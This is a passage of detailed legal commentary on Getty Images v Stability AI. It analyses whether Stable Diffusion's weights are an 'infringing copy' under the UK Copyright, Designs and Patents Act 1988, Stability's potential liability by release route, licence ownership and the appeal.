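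This version of the argument has its own difficulty, because Parliament did consider electronic delivery in 1988. Section 24(2) of the CDPA makes a person liable for transmitting a work over a telecommunications system, other than to the public, if they know or have reason to believe that its reception will produce infringing copies. That provision treats the copy as made where the transmission is received, so nothing has been imported. The judge dismissed the Act's provisions on broadcasting and transmission because they had "nothing whatever to do with the storage of electronic copies" (para 581). That reasoning is fair for storage, but Getty's claim depended on the electronic delivery of the model.

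Authors would also have more protection under the physical reading than paragraph 590 suggests. Anyone who downloads a pirated novel in Britain makes a copy there, which is primary infringement. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, think it is increasingly arguable that Parliament meant the rules on primary infringement to deal with intangible infringements like this. Getty could not use those rules against people who downloaded Stable Diffusion, because it had conceded that the model contained no copies of its works.

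### The objection from EU law

Goossens and Shandler (2025) argue in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, published by the law firm Latham & Watkins, that the judge overlooked EU law that Britain kept after Brexit. A 2001 EU directive gives authors a distribution right, which lets them control the first sale of copies of their works. The EU Court of Justice said in *Art & Allposters* that this right concerns each "tangible object" incorporating a work. The court relied partly on the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty, whose signatories agreed that "copies" in this context meant copies that can circulate as tangible objects. EU law deals with online delivery through other rights, including the rights to reproduce a work and to make it available to the public. On this view, an "article" in the CDPA must also be physical.

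The judge's use of *Austro-Mechana* does not answer Goossens and Shandler's objection, because EU law can treat a cloud copy as a reproduction and still limit the distribution right to physical objects. But *Art & Allposters* was about the distribution right, and the word "article" in sections 22 and 23 comes from a British Act older than the directive. Goossens and Shandler say the distribution right now governs all importing of copies, but they quote no decision applying it to those sections, which also cover acts such as possession in the course of a business. Their objection is a serious reason to revisit the holding, but it doesn't show that the judge was bound to decide the other way.

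They also ask how the holding might affect resale. Once a copyright owner has sold a physical book, the buyer can generally resell it, because the right to control distribution of that copy is exhausted. The judgment doesn't establish that the buyer of an e-book could do the same, because it interpreted "article" for secondary infringement and did not consider exhaustion.

### Software, e-books and games

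The holding is not limited to AI models. Ives, Houston and Barker say in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* that it will apply more widely, and they expect copyright owners to welcome it. When the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, the judge referred to "intangible articles such as software".

Suppose a website sells pirated copies of a design program, and a UK architecture practice downloads one for its staff. If the practice has reason to believe the program is pirated, it has imported an infringing copy and possesses it in the course of its business, and the website has sold and distributed one. The same goes for an e-book or a game. But someone who downloads a game only to play at home falls within section 22's exemption for private and domestic use, though they may still be liable for copying it.

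In ordinary piracy cases, the holding mostly gives copyright owners a second way to sue people they could already sue. Every download makes a new copy, and an owner suing for primary infringement doesn't have to prove what the defendant knew. The holding is more useful against people who deal in files without copying them, such as a seller who offers a pirated game for sale in Britain before anyone has downloaded it.

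Other judges are also free to depart from this holding, because Getty lost on the next question and the result did not depend on the meaning of "article". Popple and Acton thought Stability would probably ask the Court of Appeal to reverse the holding. It also did little to help Getty win. The judge had accepted that an article can be intangible because an electronic copy can be, and Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of anything.

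## Why is the model not an "infringing copy"?

Getty won on the meaning of "article", but sections 22 and 23 apply only to an article that is also an infringing copy. The High Court judge agreed with Stability on this second requirement. She held that an infringing copy must have been a copy of the work at some point, even if only for an instant, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never been one.

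### Section 27 and the hypothetical it requires

Section 27 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines "infringing copy" in two main ways. Under subsection (2), an article is an infringing copy if "its making constituted an infringement" of copyright. This covers articles made in Britain, such as a pirated CD pressed in Birmingham.

Subsection (3) covers imports, such as CDs pressed in a factory abroad. A disc is an infringing copy if someone has imported it into the UK, or proposes to, and making it there would have infringed copyright.

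Under this test, it does not matter whether making the article was legal where it happened. A disc pressed legally in a country where copyright in the songs has expired could still be an infringing copy in the UK. The subsection can even cover genuine goods, because it also applies if making the article in the UK would have breached an exclusive licence. Subsection (5) makes an exception for goods that the copyright owner has already put on the market in the European Economic Area. For Stable Diffusion, the judge had to imagine the training taking place in the UK, so she did not have to decide whether it was lawful in America.

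A pirated CD is easily an infringing copy, whether the test is how it was made or what it contains, because pressing the disc also copies the songs onto it. For the model weights, the two tests give different answers. Training copied photographs, but it put the copies on Amazon's disks and in the memory of its processors, not in the weights. Getty therefore needed the test to depend on how the weights were made, and Stability needed it to depend on what they contained.

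### Getty's argument, step by step

Getty's case can be set out as five steps:

1. Training copies Getty's photographs, because the software stores them, and electronic storage is a form of copying under section 17.
2. Training is the making of the weights. Repeated exposure to the photographs turns random numbers into a working model.
3. If Stability had made the weights in the UK, their making would therefore have infringed the copyright in the photographs.
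4. People in the UK have imported the weights by downloading them.
5. The weights are therefore an infringing copy under section 27(3), whether or not they contain a copy of any photograph.

Stability did not dispute the facts behind the first two steps. The law firm Wiggin (2025) notes that both sides accepted that training on Getty's works involved storing them. They also agreed that making the weights required repeated exposure to the training data, which Getty said "fundamentally alters" the weights' composition (para 549). The judge accepted the fourth step once she had decided that an article could be intangible.

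The third step is difficult because the Act applies if making the article "constituted" an infringement, whereas Getty, in the judge's summary, relied on its making having "involved" one. Suppose a UK furniture factory cuts its chairs with pirated software. Running the software copies it into a computer's memory, so making each chair involves an infringement, but few people would call the chair an infringing copy of the software.

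Getty could argue that the chair is different because the photographs directly change the weights, while the software is only a tool. The difference is real, but section 27 does not mention one thing's influence on another. Relying on the photographs' effect on the finished weights would also make it harder for Getty to treat the weights' contents as irrelevant.

Getty needed to show only that the actual training of the model included copying Getty's photographs. An analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, describes Getty's case as a "but for" argument, meaning that Stability could not have made the model without Getty's images in the training data. That would have been harder to show, because Getty's photographs were a small part of the dataset and Stability could probably have trained a similar model without them.

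Stability argued in its defence that the model could not be an infringing copy because it stored no infringing copies. According to Pinsent Masons, Stability maintained this even assuming that it had trained the model on infringing copies and that users could generate infringing pictures with it. Stability also called Getty's interpretation "exorbitant", because training had not stored or reproduced the images in the weights. It separately argued that the training took place in the United States and that the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work" (para 550).

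### The memory chip in *Sony v Ball*

Both sides relied on *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (2004) (*Sony v Ball*), a case about video games. Mr Justice Laddie had to decide whether a memory chip could become an infringing copy by holding part of a game for a fraction of a second.

Sony sold the PlayStation 2 console and games for it on CD and DVD. Ordinary equipment could copy the game data but not the hidden codes on Sony's discs, and the console would not run a disc without those codes. The codes also tied each game to one of three regions, so a Japanese game would not run on a European console. Gaynor Ball dealt in the Messiah 2, a chip that went inside the console and made it run copied discs and games from other regions. Sony sued Ball and six others, and asked for judgment against Ball without a trial.

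Part of Sony's claim depended on section 296 of the CDPA, which originally prohibited selling a device designed to defeat copy protection if the seller knew, or had reason to believe, that people would use it "to make infringing copies". The Messiah 2 did not copy discs, and nobody argued that a genuine Japanese game was an infringing copy, so Sony had to identify some other infringing copy.

It found one inside the console. During play, the console reads the program and artwork from the disc into a random access memory (RAM) chip. Ball's barrister accepted that this copying infringed copyright if done without a licence. But he said an infringing copy had to be an "article", meaning a tangible substance, and that a RAM chip didn't qualify because it held the copy for only a small fraction of a second. He conceded that a permanent memory chip would count, as would an erasable chip wiped after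 a second or two, but he could not say how short a time was too short.

Laddie rejected the argument. He said the chip was always an article, but was "only an infringing article for a short time", while it held the copy. In a passage that became central to Getty's case, he said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that a court has to judge it at that moment. It does not matter whether the article remains a copy, since "retention as a copy is no part of the definition" (para 15 of his judgment). He added that section 17(6) of the CDPA treats transient copies as copies, so it would be inconsistent if filling the chip infringed copyright but the filled chip was not an infringing copy.

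Getty read the passage as a general definition, under which an article's status depends on its history and not on its contents. It said its case was stronger than Sony's. A RAM chip has no game in it when it leaves the factory and becomes an infringing copy only when a console loads a game into it. In training, the copying happens while the model is being made, so Getty said the model is an infringing copy "as soon as it is made" (para 594).

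Stability pointed out that Sony's chip had contained a copy. It accepted that a transient copy is enough and that an article does not have to retain it. But it said that the article must contain a copy at some point, and the weights never contained one.

Stability's reading fits the case better. Ball's barrister had admitted that the chip contained a copy and disputed only whether it lasted long enough, so Laddie was answering a question about duration. When he said that retention "as a copy" was unnecessary, he was discussing something that had already been a copy. Getty's reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Laddie's paragraph. If all that mattered was how the chip was made, it would still be an infringing copy after the game was no longer stored in it, but Laddie said it was one only for a short time.

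The "making" in Laddie's judgment must have been the loading of the game, when the chip came to hold a copy, because the manufacture of the chip was innocent. By the same reasoning, the infringing copies from a training run in Britain would be Amazon's disks and the processors' memory chips, because the software puts the photographs there. Nobody imported those disks or chips into the UK.

### Why there must be a copy

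The judge first considered what "infringing copy" means. Getty had argued in opening that because section 27 defines the phrase, there was little room to look elsewhere in the Act for its meaning. Stability replied that defining a phrase does not remove the ordinary meaning of its words, and the judge agreed (para 595).

She relied on a pensions case, *G4S Plc v G4S Trustees Ltd*. Mr Justice Nugee (2018) had to decide whether employees were still in "pensionable service" after their scheme stopped crediting them with new years of membership but kept the link to their final salary. Suppose the scheme pays one-sixtieth of final salary for each year, and an employee has 20 years when the crediting stops. On a salary of £60,000, the pension would be £20,000 a year. If the employee stays and the salary rises to £90,000, the pension will be £30,000, although the number of years is still 20.

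The Pensions Act 1995 defines pensionable service as service that "qualifies the member" for a pension or other benefits. Each side said that the natural meaning of those words supported its case. Nugee said that a defined expression is "seldom an arbitrary label", and he used the ordinary meaning of "pensionable service", which is service that earns a pension, to help interpret the definition. He concluded that the later years earned nothing new and only fixed the amount that the earlier years had earned.

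The Getty judge said that this reasoning applied directly to "infringing copy", because Parliament had not chosen the word "copy" arbitrarily (para 596). The principle supports her view but does not settle the point, because Nugee said that he ultimately had to interpret the words of the definition and that the ordinary meaning was only part of the material. He also accepted that the definition went beyond the usual idea of pensionable service, since it could include an employee whose only benefit was a payment on death.

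Section 17 gives the judge firmer support. It defines "copying and copies" as reproducing the work in any material form, and the definition applies throughout the copyright part of the CDPA, which includes section 27. She concluded that an infringing copy must involve a reproduction of the work, and said she could not see how an article could be an infringing copy if it had "never consisted of/stored/contained a copy" (para 597).

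Other parts of section 27 are consistent with her conclusion, although she made little use of them. Subsection (4) deals with doubts about whether copyright existed when someone made an article, and it applies once a party has shown "that the article is a copy of the work". Subsection (6) lists further items that the Act treats as infringing copies in particular circumstances, including some recordings that people make at home to watch a broadcast later, and every item is a copy. Neither subsection proves that subsections (2) and (3) are also limited to copies, but Getty could not point to anything in the section that is plainly an infringing copy without being a copy.

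Stability did not argue that an article must keep a copy to be an infringing copy, and the judge also corrected Getty for presenting the dispute that way. She agreed that containing a copy briefly is enough. On her reading of *Sony v Ball*, an article becomes an infringing copy when the reproduction occurs and stops being one when it no longer contains the copy (para 598). The remaining dispute was whether an article can be an infringing copy if it was made with the help of infringing copies but never contained one.

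She held that such an article is not an infringing copy (para 600). It did not matter that the copying happened while the model was being made. Exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She treated the storage of photographs during development as irrelevant to the status of the finished model, and called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived". She nevertheless thought the point suitable for the Court of Appeal and gave Getty permission to appeal, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports.

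The court held as a matter of law that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy, and found as a matter of fact that Stable Diffusion's weights never did. The factual finding needed little argument because Getty had conceded that the model was not a copy of its works and did not store any. If another claimant proved that a model did contain a copy of a photograph, the legal rule would not help the developer.

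The rule also does not depend on where training took place, so Stability's point that this happened in the United States was not essential to the ruling. Section 27(2) uses the same words about the making of an article, so weights trained in Manchester would not be an infringing copy either if they never contained a copy of the photographs. However, anyone who copied the photographs in Manchester without permission could face a claim for primary infringement.

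### What "making" the weights means

The judge's second reason concerns the word "making". She distinguished creating the information in the weights from producing a record of it. In her view, only producing the record counts as making an intangible article (para 601). On Getty's case, the record is what enters the UK, so the court has to decide whether producing that record in the UK would infringe copyright.

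This undermines the second step of Getty's argument. If making the weights means recording the finished numbers, it is a separate act from training the network on photographs. Writing those numbers to a file reproduces a photograph only if the numbers contain one.

The judge admitted in a footnote that "making" is harder to apply to an intangible article than to a physical one. She did not think this difficulty justified either limiting "article" to physical objects or giving "making" the broad meaning Getty wanted.

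During training, a neural network learns and records at the same time, whereas a writer can work out a story before putting any of it on paper. The weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and the software overwrites them at every step, so it produces a new record each time the network learns something. The glossary to the judgment describes a checkpoint as a file recording the current state of training, and versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion were checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint is a separate act that fits the judge's description of "making", but by then training has already produced the record in memory.

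For this reason the second argument is weaker on its own. If an infringing copy did not have to be a copy, Stability would need the court to accept that only saving the file, and not the last adjustment of the weights, counted as "making" the model. The first argument does not depend on that distinction. Even if "making" covered all of training, the weights would not be an infringing copy on the judge's reading, because they never contained a copy.

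The two arguments lead to the same result in simple cases. Pressing a CD reproduces the songs because the disc contains them, while writing weights that contain no photograph doesn't reproduce one. If the weights did contain a photograph, writing them to a file could reproduce it, and a developer could not avoid infringement merely by separating the file from the earlier training.

### The purpose of the Act

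Getty's last argument was about the law's purpose. Its barrister, Lindsay Lane KC, stressed the importance of stopping people from avoiding British copyright by carrying out infringing acts abroad and importing "the fruits of those acts". Rules on secondary infringement exist for much the same reason.

The judge replied that the Act protects copyright owners against infringement involving copying. She said that if the model is not itself an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended it to count as one, and dealing in it falls outside the policy of the Act (para 602).

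The judge's reply to Lane is partly circular. The parties were arguing about the meaning of "infringing copy", and the judge assumed a meaning that the purpose of the legislation was supposed to help find. The reply works only if the earlier reasoning about section 17 has already shown that the purpose is to control copies. On that view, an importer of pirated CDs brings in copies of the songs, while an importer of the weights brings in something made partly by using Getty's photographs. The policy against evasion clearly applies to the CDs, but it does not show that Parliament wanted to control the weights.

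The judge had been more willing to rely on the legislation's purpose when she interpreted "article", but there she was applying a law about copies to copies in a new form. Getty's reading of "infringing copy" would have extended that law to things that were not copies in any form. The two rulings are consistent if the purpose of these sections is to stop trade in copies, but harder to reconcile if it is, more generally, to stop people profiting in Britain from copying done elsewhere.

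In a later part of *Sony v Ball*, which the judge did not rely on, Laddie also put the wording of the Act ahead of an argument about evasion. Ball said that he exported about 90% of his Messiah 2 chips. Customers abroad would copy games into memory only in their own countries, and nobody proposed to bring their consoles to Britain, so those copies were not infringing copies under section 27. Sony's barrister warned that a trader could avoid liability by operating in one country and selling only to others. Laddie still refused to extend section 296 to those sales because it required the making of infringing copies, "for better or worse". He was interpreting a different section and the goods were leaving the country, so his decision does not refute Getty's point about imports. But it makes *Sony v Ball* harder to rely on as authority for extending section 27 to prevent evasion.

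### Four articles under the two readings

The parties also argued about analogies, most of them put forward by Stability. The judge set these aside as too controversial to be useful (para 561), but her test can still be applied to some simple cases and compared with Getty's.

| Article | Does it ever contain a copy of the work? | Infringing copy on the judge's test? | On Getty's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
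| Pirated CD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory chip during play of a copied game | Yes, for a fraction of a second | Yes, but only while it holds the copy | Yes |
| Weights that hold a memorised photograph | Possibly, if what they retain counts as a reproduction | The court did not decide | Yes |
| Weights trained on a photograph that hold no copy of it | No | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the articles were made in the UK or imported there, and that nobody had permission to copy the work. The two readings clearly disagree only about the fourth article, which is the one Getty chose to argue about. Getty could not base an argument on the third because it had conceded that the model stored no copies of its works.

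The judge's wording does not rule out such an argument. If a model's weights retain enough of a photograph to output a near-identical version, a claimant could say that those weights have "stored" or "contained" a copy. Section 17 refers to reproduction "in any material form", and a copy can take a different form from the original. Under section 17(3), for example, a three-dimensional version of a two-dimensional artistic work counts as a copy. A developer could reply that the weights are only numbers for calculating pictures, and that no reproduction exists until a user runs the model. The judge did not have to decide between these arguments, and her statement that Stable Diffusion stores none of Getty's works does not settle the question for a model that has memorised one.

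A claimant who won on the third case would also win less than Getty sought. Sections 22 and 23 concern an infringing copy "of the work", so the claimant would have to show that the weights contained a copy of a particular photograph, or of a substantial part of it. On Getty's reading, the weights would have been an infringing copy of every protected photograph copied without permission to train them, including those that left no recoverable trace.

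## What would Stability have been liable for if Getty's reading were right?

The ruling on "infringing copy" was enough to dismiss Getty's secondary infringement claim, but the High Court judge also made findings about what Stability had supplied and what it knew, in case she was wrong about the law (para 603). She described the issue as "a pure question of law" when she gave Getty permission to appeal, so if Getty wins, her findings of fact would be the starting point for deciding what Stability is liable for.

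The court found that, even if the weights were an infringing copy because training them involved copying Getty's photographs, Stability would be liable only for versions of the model that it had itself supplied for download in the UK, and only over photographs for which Getty has the right to sue.

### Downloads from Stability's own pages

Stability published the weights of v2.0, v2.1, XL 0.9, XL Base 1.0 and XL Turbo on Hugging Face. The judge had accepted that an article can be intangible, and she held that downloading the weights to a device in the UK amounts to importing them (para 604).

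Stephan Auerhahn, a former infrastructure engineer at Stability, agreed in cross-examination that people had downloaded v2.x and XL to many computers in the UK. The judge found the same and thought the number might run into millions. Stability did not dispute this in closing. The judgment gives no count for the UK.

The judge did not decide who the importer was. If someone in Leeds downloads the weights, the importer may be that person, or it may be Stability, because it offered them for download. This makes no difference under section 27(3), because the weights can become an infringing copy whoever imports them. But only the importer is liable under section 22. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the judge found that Stability's offer of the weights and the downloads that followed "amounted to 'importation'", but this summary does not identify the importer either.

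The judge was clearer about distribution. She held that Stability was responsible for distributing v2.x and XL in the course of business through Hugging Face, which would infringe under section 23 if the weights were an infringing copy. She cited section 23(d), which covers distribution that harms the copyright owner but is not in the course of a business. This appears to be a slip, because section 23(c) covers distribution in the course of a business.

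The judge also did not say where the distribution took place. The evidence did not clearly show where Hugging Face keeps its servers, and Getty's barrister said the court no longer needed to decide the point (para 100). If the servers are abroad, Stability might have argued that it distributed the weights there and that British users brought them into Britain. She evidently thought that supplying the weights to computers in Britain was enough.

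From December 2023 Stability also offered XL Turbo on new terms under a licensing programme. The judge inferred from how long it had been available that some of those downloads were in the UK, and she applied the same finding on distribution.

Under Getty's reading, a design studio that used v2.1 for paid work could also be liable if it had the necessary knowledge. The exemption for private and domestic use would protect a hobbyist who downloaded the model. Getty sued only Stability, so the judge made no findings about users.

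### Why the first release falls outside

People could also download v1.1 to v1.4 from Hugging Face pages belonging to CompVis, the university research group. The judge found that Stability was not directly liable for that release (para 131).

Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, so it had to prove that Stability itself had released the weights. It was not enough that Stability had paid for the computers, commissioned the work or procured someone else to do it (para 107).

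Getty had some evidence that Stability itself released the model. Stability admitted in its defence that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In a chat on 26 July 2022, its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that the model would go out on both CompVis's and Stability's GitHub pages. But Stability had no GitHub page at the time of the release, and in its announcements it sent people to CompVis for the code and weights.

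Other documents pointed to CompVis. The licence for v1.x named the copyright owners as Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser "and contributors", and the CompVis page thanked Stability for "a generous compute donation". Three months later Stability released v2.0 on its own pages, under a licence that named Stability as a copyright owner.

Getty asked the judge to draw an inference from Stability's decision not to call Richard Vencu, who had taken part in some of the chats, as a witness. The judge accepted that he might have had relevant evidence, but refused to draw the inference because the documents already pointed against it (para 130).

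The finding is well supported on the case Getty argued. It does not show that a company can always avoid liability by paying a university to publish a model, because a claimant could argue joint liability, which Getty chose not to do. It also leaves open whether CompVis infringed copyright, since CompVis was not a defendant.

Even on Getty's reading, Stability could not be liable for the 200,000 downloads that TechCrunch reported in October 2022, because they all came before v2.0, the earliest version for which it could be liable.

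### Why hosted services are not caught

DreamStudio and the Developer Platform, which let other companies' software use the model, ran on computers outside the UK and sent back only pictures. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio did not import the model or transfer a copy of it to the UK. The judge said that whatever the statute meant, "there could never be any act of secondary infringement" in providing remote software services, and she applied the same reasoning to the Developer Platform (para 604).

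Her word "never" is right for a service whose servers are abroad, as Stability's were, but too broad if it covers every hosted service. A company might import the weights and run them on a server in Manchester. Its customers would still receive only pictures, but the company would have imported the weights and would possess them in the course of a business. Sections 22 and 23 cover those acts if the weights are an infringing copy.

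Getty's reading would make Stability liable for supplying v2.1 through Hugging Face but not through DreamStudio, even though the model, its training and the photographs are the same in both cases. A win for Getty would mainly affect developers who publish their weights. A developer who kept the weights on foreign servers could still serve British customers without committing secondary infringement.

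The judgment is inconsistent about v1.6. At paragraph 604(iv) the judge listed it among the versions Stability had distributed through Hugging Face. But at paragraph 45 she said that Stability had not published the weights for v1.6 and that it did not appear to be available for download. She also left it out of her list of downloadable versions at paragraph 604(ii). Its inclusion in paragraph 604(iv) is probably a mistake. If v1.6 was only ever a hosted model, supplying it would not infringe even on Getty's reading.

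### What Stability knew

Stability argued that it lacked the required knowledge because it did not know or believe that the model reproduced any of its training data. That would not be a defence on Getty's reading, under which the contents of the weights do not matter. The judge therefore asked what Stability had known about the training (para 605).

Stability called no witness to deal with this, so she relied mainly on its admissions and internal documents. She found that Stability knew or had reason to believe that:

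- copyright protected photographs of this kind;
- the model's training data came from LAION's datasets;
- those datasets came from scraping the web without copyright owners' consent;
- the data included pictures with Getty's watermarks, because the model could not otherwise have drawn them.

The earliest of the internal documents is a chat of 7 June 2022, about eleven weeks before the public release of v1.x. The participants, who included Mostaque, discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset". They thought they might be able to train only on public domain material, depending on the legal and public relations fight. They also expected people to complain that the model had used their work without payment, and predicted "a ton of noise" even if the use turned out to be legal (para 607).

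On 4 February 2023 Rombach and others discussed removing watermarked pictures from the training data. The same chat includes the estimate that these pictures made up half of the data. Four days later Joe Penna of Stability told colleagues that every model then in staging and development, including XL, was "not releasable" because of copyright issues. His examples were copied logos and artworks in the models' output, so the email is weaker evidence of what Stability knew about training. But it does show that staff saw copyright as an obstacle months before Stability published the XL weights.

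Getty's letter of claim is more direct evidence of what Stability knew. It reached Stability on 16 January 2023 and alleged that someone had scraped about 12 million links to Getty content and used them to train models without consent. The first downloadable XL weights came out that June, so every XL download came after the letter. But Stability had released v2.0 on 24 November 2022, almost eight weeks before the letter arrived. For v2.x downloads in those weeks, Getty would have to rely on the June 2022 chat and on what Stability generally knew about its data. The judge did not make separate findings for different dates.

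The June 2022 chat also suggests that some participants did not know whether the training was lawful. A developer might argue that it knew all the facts but reasonably believed that the law allowed what it was doing. The judge did not discuss that argument, and Stability may no longer be able to use it. After the trial, the parties gave her an agreed "decision tree", a chart of the questions she had to answer. It recorded that Stability admitted knowledge if Getty's interpretation of the Act was correct. She had not understood this to be Stability's position during the trial, so she also made findings on knowledge (para 609).

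Both the admission and the findings depend on Getty's interpretation. A claimant who argued instead that the weights contained a memorised photograph would have to prove that the developer knew, or had reason to believe, that the photograph was there. Stability's original defence would then be relevant.

### Which photographs Getty could sue over

Getty also had to show that it owned the copyright in the photographs or had an exclusive licence. The parties tested this on 28 sample works. Getty dropped four during the case, and by the end of the trial Stability disputed ownership of only five others.

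Getty's claim failed on two of the five works, both photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane. Getty argued that the photographer, Mark Kolbe, had worked for Getty Images Sales Australia, which had passed the copyright on. Getty's personnel records listed that company as his employer from 1998, but it did not exist until 2006. The only contract in evidence was with a different Getty company, and no evidence showed that that company had transferred the copyright to any of the claimants (paras 626 to 635).

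Getty won the other three. The paperwork for a 2011 picture by Rick Diamond was inconclusive, but the judge accepted a Getty manager's evidence that the main American company employed the photographers in its Los Angeles office. The other two were portraits by Andreas Rentz, a staff photographer in Germany. Stability argued that his contract only licensed his pictures to his employer, but the judge held that an employer owns what its staff photographers produce unless they agree otherwise, and that this contract contained no such agreement.

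The licensed works raised a larger problem because Getty relies on licences from tens of thousands of contributors. Under section 92 of the CDPA, an exclusive licence must be in writing, signed by or for the copyright owner, and exclude everyone else, including the owner. Without one, Getty cannot sue over a licensed photograph. The court interpreted 14 sample agreements, and each interpretation applies to the similar agreements that the sample represents.

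| Type of agreement | Sample numbers | Exclusive under section 92? |
|---|---|---|
| Getty contributor agreements, 2007 to 2011 | 2, 3, 8, 10, 11, 13, 30, 32 | No |
| Getty contributor agreements, 2014 to 2018 | 17, 19 | Yes |
| Later iStock agreements | 36, 37, 38 | Yes |
| iStock agreement used in 2006 | 33 | No final ruling |

The judge's reasons at paragraph 700 cover number 8, but she left it out of her formal conclusions. She also left out number 33, although she found that one photographer had signed an agreement on those terms.

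Getty lost on the earlier contributor agreements because they defined "Getty Images" in a way that the judge read as granting rights to the whole group of companies. New York law, which governed these agreements, allows several companies to share an exclusive licence, but English law does not. The agreements from 2014 onwards said that Getty's main American company could sublicense its rights to the others. That would have been pointless if the others already had the rights, so the judge held that these agreements licensed only the main American company.

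Stability relied on a clause in the iStock agreements that seemed to let photographers license their own pictures "occasionally". The judge thought the clause referred to the limited rights that photographers kept under other clauses, such as selling prints and T-shirts, and that it was too vague to enforce if it meant anything wider (paras 723 and 724).

The loss of the earlier agreements may have a limited effect, because both sides accepted that a new agreement replaces the old one and covers everything the photographer has already submitted (para 654). A photographer who joined in 2008 and later signed the 2014 terms could therefore have given Getty an exclusive licence over the older pictures too.

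The photographer must have signed, but clicking "I Accept" or typing "I agree" is enough. When Getty moved iStock contributors to new terms in about 2017, it treated those who ignored the form as having accepted. It conceded at trial that they had not signed. The judge refused to assume that most contributors had signed, or to apply her findings about individual signatures to anyone else (paras 740 to 743).

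Thomas Barwick's company owns the copyright in seven of the sample works and is itself a claimant, so it can sue over those works whether or not its licences to Getty are exclusive.

### The number of works and additional damages

Getty asked the judge to find that training each version had involved at least close to millions of its works. She refused, calling the proposed finding vague and irrelevant to the claims that remained (para 751). She gave little weight to Getty's count because the witness who presented it had a limited understanding of how it was produced. Stability's admission about the 12.3 million Getty items in a LAION subset did not settle the number either, because the court would have had to establish who owned the copyright in each item.

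A successful appeal would not by itself establish that Stability infringed copyright in millions of photographs. Getty has a good case on most of the sample works, but it would need further evidence, or an agreement with Stability, to extend the result to the rest of its collection.

The judge also refused additional damages. Section 97(2) of the CDPA lets a court award more than ordinary compensation, particularly where the infringement was flagrant. Getty accused Stability of a "cavalier attitude" to its rights and of infringing them "on a blatant and widespread scale". The judge rejected the copyright part of this claim mainly because Getty had proved no copyright infringement (para 755). If Getty won its appeal, that reason would no longer apply, and the internal chats would be relevant to whether the infringement was flagrant. The court would still have to decide how much weight to give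 the chats, since the law was unsettled when Stability released the models.

### Liability by route

The table shows Stability's position if the weights are an infringing copy because of how they were trained. It assumes that, for each version, Getty can prove its rights in at least one photograph used in training.

| Version and route | Does the user receive the weights? | Would Stability be liable for secondary infringement? |
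|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4, downloaded from CompVis pages | Yes | No, because CompVis released them |
| v1.x, through DreamStudio or Stability's API | No | No |
| v2.0 and v2.1, downloaded from Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, for distribution |
| v2.x, through DreamStudio or Stability's API | No | No |
| XL 0.9, XL Base 1.0 and XL Turbo, downloaded from Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, for distribution |
| XL Turbo, downloaded under the licensing programme | Yes | Yes, for distribution |
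| XL, through DreamStudio or Stability's API | No | No |
| v1.6, through DreamStudio or Stability's API | No | No, although paragraph 604(iv) lists it as distributed through Hugging Face |

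## What is the Court of Appeal being asked to change?

The findings on downloads, knowledge and ownership will matter only if a higher court accepts Getty's reading of "infringing copy". Getty asked for permission to appeal in December 2025, six weeks after losing. The High Court trial judge allowed Getty to appeal on copyright but refused to let Stability appeal on trade marks (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), [2025] EWHC 3343 (Ch)). The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. According to reports that month, judgment was expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

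### The permission judgment

A party that loses in the High Court needs permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal. A judge can grant it if the appeal has a real prospect of success or if there is some other compelling reason to hear it. The trial judge thought Getty's appeal met both conditions.

The judge said that the dispute was about interpreting a statute, a matter "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (para 8 of the permission judgment). This is compatible with her having called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" six weeks earlier. A real prospect of success only has to be more than fanciful, and a judge confident of her own answer can still recognise that other judges might disagree.

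The compelling reason was that no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and the answer could affect other software too. The judge did not accept that every one of Getty's grounds had a real prospect of success, but she let Getty argue them all because she saw no reason to "salami-slice" them (para 10).

She also called the appeal a pure question of law. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts this, because the judge's decision also depended on complicated findings about the model and on Getty's concessions (paras 552 to 560 of the trial judgment). That is a fair description of the trial, but the appeal can avoid most of the facts. Getty says the contents of the weights are irrelevant, so the court can accept every finding about them and still decide whether the statute requires a copy. The facts would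 matter more if the court looked for a middle position, such as a rule that the article must contain some recognisable trace of the work, but neither side prepared its evidence for such a test.

Stability wanted to challenge the ruling that watermarks in some of the model's pictures had infringed Getty's trade marks. In two of its three main grounds, it disputed the judge's findings about what had happened in the UK. She replied that she had reviewed the evidence at length, including Stability's concessions, and that her findings were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable" (para 13).

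The other ground concerned the average consumer, the notional customer whose likely reaction a court considers in a trade mark case. Stability argued that a watermark both makes a picture unusable and identifies the owner so that people can buy a licence. It said most users would discard a picture with a watermark, so they were not looking at the mark as consumers. The judge said Stability had produced no evidence for this at trial and had not explained why somebody could not respond to both purposes at once. Stability also argued that it was illogical for a consumer to take the watermark as a sign of where the picture came from. The judge said this assumed too much sophistication (para 14).

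Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission. Popple and Acton thought a ruling might clarify the risks of trade marks appearing in AI outputs, but that the available grounds were limited and Stability might prefer to cut its losses. If Stability got permission, the court would also have to consider whether Getty could appeal the part of its trade mark claim that it had lost, about harm to its reputation. It is unclear whether Stability applied.

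CMS reports that at the December hearing the judge also ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including almost £4.4 million on account, and ordered an inquiry into the damages Stability owed for trade mark infringement. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* puts Getty's own reported spending at around £7 million. Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file its appeal.

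### Getty's grounds and Stability's reply

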